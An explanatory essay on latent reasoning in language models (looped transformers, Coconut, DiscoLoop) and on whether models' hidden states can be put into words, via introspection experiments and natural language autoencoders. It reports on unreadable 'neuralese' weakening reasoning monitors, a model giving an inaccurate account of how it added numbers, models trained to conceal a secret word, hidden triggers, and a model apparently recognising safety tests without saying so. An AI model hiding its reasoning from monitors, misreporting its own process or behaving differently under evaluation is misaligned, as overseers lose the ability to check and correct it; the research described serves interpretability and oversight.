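The rearrangement task is the same kind of problem as following the five balls. The looped model solved it in six loops, the number of rounds it takes to combine 64 items in pairs. Written reasoning solved it in 32 steps. On the task of producing random valid colourings of a network, the model that sampled its steps covered the possibilities much more evenly, while the looped model repeatedly produced a small share of them.

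### What tokens are good for

Choosing a token throws information away, but some of that information is error. Suppose a model has to store the number 7 for 100 steps, and each step shifts the stored value by up to 0.1. The errors could add up to as much as 10. If the model rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, each error is removed before the next one occurs. A single error of more than 0.5 would still turn the 7 into an 8, but the wrong number would appear at a specific step, where the model can find and correct it when it rereads its work. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* mentions this kind of error correction as a possible reason people rely on words to think. It adds that if a network had to learn similar bottlenecks to perform well, there would be less to gain from replacing transformers.

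The full-bandwidth transformer shows that the problem is real but manageable. When Wang and colleagues trained it with at most two passes, the feedback became unstable over longer runs. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this, and the model then remained stable even after 1,000 passes. The researchers don't know exactly why three passes are enough. They also added a little random noise to the hidden states during training to teach the model to tolerate errors. A stable vector can still be wrong, though. This model also receives a token at every step, which may help limit errors, whereas Coconut receives none during its latent steps.

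A network can also do some rounding without writing anything. In the Anthropic experiments with mixtures of two countries, the middle layers usually settled on one country or the other. It is unknown whether a model could rely on this over thousands of latent steps.

Tokens also make training more efficient. A model can learn from a written chain of thought in one parallel pass, because the whole text already exists. Coconut needs seven sequential forward passes to train on an example with six latent steps. The newer designs need only two or three parallel passes for part of the training, so this objection to latent reasoning is weaker than it was in 2024. *13 Arguments* also notes that companies now use much more of their computing power for later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, where models have to generate their answers token by token anyway.

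Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to latent steps because the usual method changes the probabilities of tokens, and a latent step has no token. *The Weight of Silence* cites one group that found no benefit from applying the method to a model like Coconut, and another that found no significant gain with a looped model. Designs that keep the tokens avoid part of this problem.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of words is that people have already written down much of their reasoning. Models can copy patterns of reasoning from proofs, worked examples and arguments, but there is no comparable collection of useful hidden states. Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions. *13 Arguments* adds that a model has to produce text in the end. If its thoughts are far from human concepts, it has to translate them, and if they are close, it gains less from keeping them as vectors. Written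 examples give models a starting point, but reinforcement learning might later lead them to better ways of reasoning.

### Using both channels

If tokens remove noise and vectors carry more information, a model might do best with both. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *DiscoLoop* while investigating why looped transformers fail at simple combinations of facts. A model may have learned that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol, but be unable to name the wife of Alice's son without writing "Bob" first.

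In an ordinary transformer, one cause is where the model stores its facts. If it identifies Bob in a middle layer but stores the fact about his wife in an earlier one, it can't go back to retrieve that fact. Looping should solve this, because the second pass runs through the same layers again.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea with two sets of 500 made-up entities. A small looped model learned individual facts about both sets, but only the first set appeared in training questions that combined two facts. The model then correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first set and only 8.3% of those about the second.

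The first loop found the correct intermediate entity ("Bob", in the example). When the researchers applied the output layer after that loop, the model gave Bob a probability of almost 100%. But the hidden state pointed in a rather different direction from Bob's vector in the lookup table. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The problem arose in the second loop, which had learned facts about Bob with the lookup table's vector as input and now received an unfamiliar one.

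The researchers then blended the two vectors between the loops, without any further training:

new state = (1 − α) × hidden state + α × token vector

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, it was close to 100% on both sets.

DiscoLoop builds this into the network. After each loop except the last, it adds a probability-weighted average of token vectors to the hidden state, much like the average that DiffusionGemma passes between rounds. This lets the model pass on a clean version of the result without choosing a single token. DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both sets. In ordinary language models with 440 million parameters, it averaged 50.5% on seven standard tests, compared with 49.3% when the loop carried only hidden states and 49.8% for a related design that carried only averaged token vectors.

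That last improvement is small, but the experiment with made-up entities is informative because its tokens were arbitrary symbols rather than words. The clean vectors helped because they were in the form the model had learned to process. This advantage comes from having a fixed set of discrete signs, and it would apply equally to signs that no human language uses.

### Do the latent steps do any work?

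A model might produce latent steps without using them. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early and made the models answer immediately. On both kinds of logic puzzle, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no latent steps. The models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it to reach the same answer.

This undermines the explanation that Coconut succeeds on ProsQA by exploring several branches in its latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspected that Coconut's advantage came from its training, since it learns from worked solutions that a model trained to answer immediately never sees. They trained individual models that could each answer immediately, write their reasoning or use latent steps. Coconut did no better on the puzzles with latent steps than without them, and for CODI the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points.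 The models may still search for the answer while they read the question, but that doesn't require feeding vectors back into the model.

On school maths, the latent steps did matter, and the researchers could often read them. They used the logit lens to find the ten highest-scoring tokens for each latent vector. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The top tokens at successive latent steps included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum. The researchers found a complete correct solution in the top tokens for as many as 65 to 93% of the problems the model got right, depending on the model. They found such solutions less often when the answer was wrong.

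These models learned by replacing written steps one at a time, or by matching a model that writes them, so it isn't surprising that their vectors still resemble the steps. A model that developed its own latent reasoning through reinforcement learning could be much harder to read.

Other tests suggest that some latent steps have almost no influence on a model's answers. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2025) swapped the reasoning for one question with the reasoning for another in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If a model uses its reasoning, the swap should make its answers much less accurate. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 19 to 50 percentage points, while swapping the latent steps of Coconut-style models lowered it by at most 3.4.

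However, Zhang and colleagues had trained the models to reason on PrOntoQA, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found can be solved without latent steps. Training therefore put little pressure on the models to use them, and many general-knowledge questions need only recall. The result shows that latent steps can go unused, but it doesn't show that this is inevitable.

*The Weight of Silence* reports a similar test on chess, with a model of 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, but the quality of the moves did not change. Replacing the latent steps with a fixed vector or adding random noise to them made no measurable difference, either before or after this training. Replacing them with zeros did, leaving only 1% of moves legal before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. The model seems to depend on having something in those positions, but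 not anything specific to the board, so its improvement must be mostly in the weights.

The full-bandwidth transformer is better evidence for latent computation, since the same weights gave better answers with the feedback on than off. But the gains were a few percentage points, and the model was still writing out its reasoning. There are good theoretical reasons to think vectors could make reasoning faster on problems with many parallel parts. There is much less evidence that today's models reason better without words. On school maths, the best latent reasoners have only roughly matched written reasoning, though they used fewer tokens.

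### Latent reasoning in deployed models

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model loops some of its layers, raising fears that the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the technique "recurrent depth". In *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) contrasts Astra with the other leading models, which keep their notes in English. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

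How much hidden reasoning this allows depends on the number of loops. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI's chief scientist has said, it can do at most about twice as much sequential computation per token as GPT-4, and it still has to write down the results of any longer reasoning. That limit would also rule out long chains of latent steps like Coconut's, which would make the model many times deeper.

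"Neuralese" is the usual name for reasoning in long chains of vectors that people can't read. *13 Arguments* sets the threshold at 10,000 consecutive major operations, such as matrix multiplications, with no readable text in between. It puts one forward pass of a deep open model at about 470. If GPT-4 is at all similar, doubling its depth would give around 1,000, well short of the threshold.

Another released model, Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly loops as Astra does. According to Xiong and colleagues, it runs its middle layers three times for each token.

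## Can what happens inside a model be put into human language?

Even if language doesn't limit how a model reasons, it could limit what people can find out about that reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other deals only with last digits. One of its features responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

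The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied with the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the sum in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

The researchers think the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its weights, so nothing required the explanation to match the method. The model also uses the last-digit feature where few people would notice any arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps to predict the year 1995, because each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction became 1998.

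The model's real method is easy to describe in English, so the model failed to report something that words can express. A model in a state that no words can express would also give a wrong answer or none. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know what is in the hidden state before they ask the model.

### Asking models what they notice

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ensured this by inserting the content himself. He recorded a model's hidden state after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words to get a vector for bread. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into it, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

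Injecting a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it notices the injection, so naming the concept is weak evidence that it noticed. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best. When he injected nothing, the released Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

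Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting it while still writing about the ocean: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, he inserted an out-of-place "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also added the bread vector to the hidden states before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So the model seems to have used its earlier hidden states, as well as the text, to decide whether the word was its own.

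Two studies from 2026 repeated the injection test on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested large Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined a smaller Gemma model in detail, both as released and without a direction in its hidden states that leads it to refuse requests.

| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
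|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and leave out incoherent answers. In all four rows, the models detected an injection much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then guess its content. Their controls give some reason for caution, because at one setting Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

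*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces Gemma's detection of injected concepts to two groups of features. By default, one group pushes the model to answer "no". An injection activates the other group, in earlier layers, which suppresses the first. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processing in later layers. The model learns to detect injections during the training that follows next-token prediction. Before that, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one.

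### What the reports are reports of

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are monitoring their hidden states at all. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my hidden state" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which they left the hidden states alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both shown Lindsey's basic result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

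Singh and colleagues point out that a very simple rule, such as reporting an injection whenever the hidden state's vector is unusually long, could pass Lindsey's test. They want evidence that a model represents facts about its own states, and they think today's results don't provide it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a less demanding standard. It counts noticing an internal anomaly as introspective access if the report depends on the anomaly, doesn't rely on the model's own output and isn't just a direct translation of the change into an answer.

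Much of this dispute is about what counts as introspection, but the models did not fail for lack of words, since the concepts had ordinary names such as "bread". Some failures look more like suppression. In trials where Qwen and Llama answered "no", Lederman and Mahowald found that the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection, before the last layers reversed this. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised its detection rate sixfold, perhaps because training had taught it to deny having thoughts. Prompts also affect accuracy. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 75% to 38% when it first read a document in favour of introspection. Similar information helped a Qwen model.

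A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that the state can't be put into words. Researchers can also train a second system to describe the model's hidden states without relying on the model's own reports.

### Translating a hidden state into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in whole sentences, where the Jacobian lens gives only separate words. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in May 2026, in a paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

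1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in the place where a word's vector would normally go. It writes four or five short passages about it, in under 500 tokens.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, never sees the hidden state. It reads the passages and tries to produce the original vector from them.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its vector closer to the original. It also uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer's more successful descriptions more likely.

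Nobody has to know the right description in advance, because the result is checked against the original vector. But a passage can score well without being true or even readable. The verbalizer also writes nonsense at first, since it has never been given a hidden state in that position. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

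They measured success as the share of the variation between hidden states that survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 4 and the reconstructions give an error of 1, the share is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The share was 30 to 40% after training on the summaries alone, and 60 to 80% by the end of training for three Claude models.

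So between a fifth and two fifths of the variation is lost, and each autoencoder covers only one layer. The descriptions also don't show how the model got from one state to the next. They take a lot of compute to produce, because describing a single hidden state takes about 500 tokens of output.

The method has still helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

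They could also turn descriptions back into vectors and use them to change what the model wrote. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would end in "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference between them to the hidden state. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

### A false description can still work

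In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a hidden state. The description may still be wrong about what the state does. People often identify things with false descriptions. If someone at a party asks about "the woman drinking coffee", a friend can tell who is meant even if her cup contains tea.

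Lek, Xia and colleagues found that this happens constantly (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). One text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a singer whose stage name is Jonn Hart. The description of the hidden state gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reconstructor can still use them, because they show that the text is about somebody's real name and two of them sound a little like Grizzell.

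The researchers tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Using only the autoencoders' descriptions, another language model could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in those descriptions. The share of claims that were false about the model could be lower, because a claim about what the model expects to come next, for instance, could be right without any support in the text so far.

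Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Both teams agree that individual details are unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens, and they recommend reading the descriptions for those. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found cases where the reconstruction depended on a particular wording even though what it said was false.

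The problem arises partly because the usual score can fail to reward true information. Suppose a hidden state points left, right, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful description. Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA, a version that also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the hidden state. If the blurred copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it is "right", so the verbalizer gets a reward. In their tests, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but didn't eliminate them.

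A verbalizer might also describe only the text the model was reading and reveal nothing about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods of this kind and found that, for some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the text already revealed. The best test is therefore whether a verbalizer can reveal something that isn't in the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the modified one and had an autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word.

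That is good evidence that the method can find hidden information, at least when the information is a word. It is harder to check a description of what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests without saying so. These signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. They prefer tests that don't depend on the description, such as one in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

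### Do people need new words?

If a model has a concept that people lack, even an honest verbalizer has no word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think this is common, and expect human and machine concepts to differ even where they seem to match. For example, calling a feature "sentiment" because it responds to happy and sad reviews encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human concept of sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the feature represents.

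They also tried teaching a model invented words by adding vectors for them to its input and adjusting only those vectors. One word came to control the length of an answer, another made answers more varied, and a third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. The first two communicate human concepts to the model. Communicating in the other direction, as with the third, is harder because people can use a label for a model's concept without understanding it.

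Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that people can describe any concept at length with the words they have, but they think long descriptions would make communication impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what a house is every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Their examples of untranslatable words support both sides. The Dutch "gezelligheid" has no English equivalent, yet they convey its gist in about a dozen words.

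A hidden state can trivially be put into words by writing out all 4,096 of its numbers, but that doesn't explain what the state means. The autoencoders offer a better test because their descriptions have to be fairly short and use ordinary language. Reconstruction became much worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut the descriptions to two or three sentences. Translating them into French made little difference, so most of the useful information was in their meaning rather than in a private code. But the descriptions also contain many false claims, so even a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have put the model's concepts into words.

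Nobody knows what the missing 20 to 40% contains. It may be noise, or detail that would take longer descriptions or more training to capture. Some of it may be impossible for the model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers as a possible example. A hidden trigger is a phrase that a model has been trained to respond to by changing its behavior. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it. People could still describe the trigger once they had found it.

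Researchers have also described structures inside models that have no one-word name, such as the helix for numbers and the curve for line lengths, though they needed formulas and diagrams as well as sentences. These successes don't show that everything inside a model can be described, because researchers are unlikely to publish what they couldn't make sense of.

### Learning a machine's concepts by example

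People can also learn a concept without having a word for it or a description of it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, which had learned chess without human games, so its knowledge need not be organised in human terms. They searched its network for vectors that corresponded to particular plans. They kept a vector only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if it helped another AI system that had not yet learned the concept.

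They then chose positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won some kind of world championship. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row, to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves themselves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the new positions than on the first ones. Their comments also suggested that they understood its plans.

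The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers also chose teachable concepts, so the result doesn't show how many other concepts human players couldn't learn. But the players learned from examples alone, without new vocabulary. People may be able to learn a concept that has no name if they can see enough examples and check their answers. Chess makes this unusually easy, because the moves are visible and the players were already experts.

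### Tests that also run through language

Researchers face a similar problem when they test what a model can do. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, points out that a text-only model can take and answer a test only in text. Someone therefore has to put an ability into words before a benchmark can measure it, and nobody can write the test if the ability can't be put into words. If it can, a model could in principle also learn to give the right answers from text, perhaps by a different method from the one people use.

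High scores on such benchmarks therefore can't show that text leaves nothing out. The things people find hardest to describe, such as a particular face or a pain, are also the hardest to include in a benchmark. How hard something is to describe depends partly on the language. English speakers describe smells much less consistently than things they see, but Trott notes that hunter-gatherers who speak Jahai describe both about equally well. A benchmark in English may miss things that one in another language could test.

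Some tests avoid the problem. Schut and colleagues could judge the grandmasters by their moves, and a model that accepts images can answer questions about a face that nobody has described. Researchers can also compare hidden states directly with something measured, as they did with the positions of stars and the similarity of colours. But this comparison requires an independent standard, and the best one available for pain is still what people say about it.
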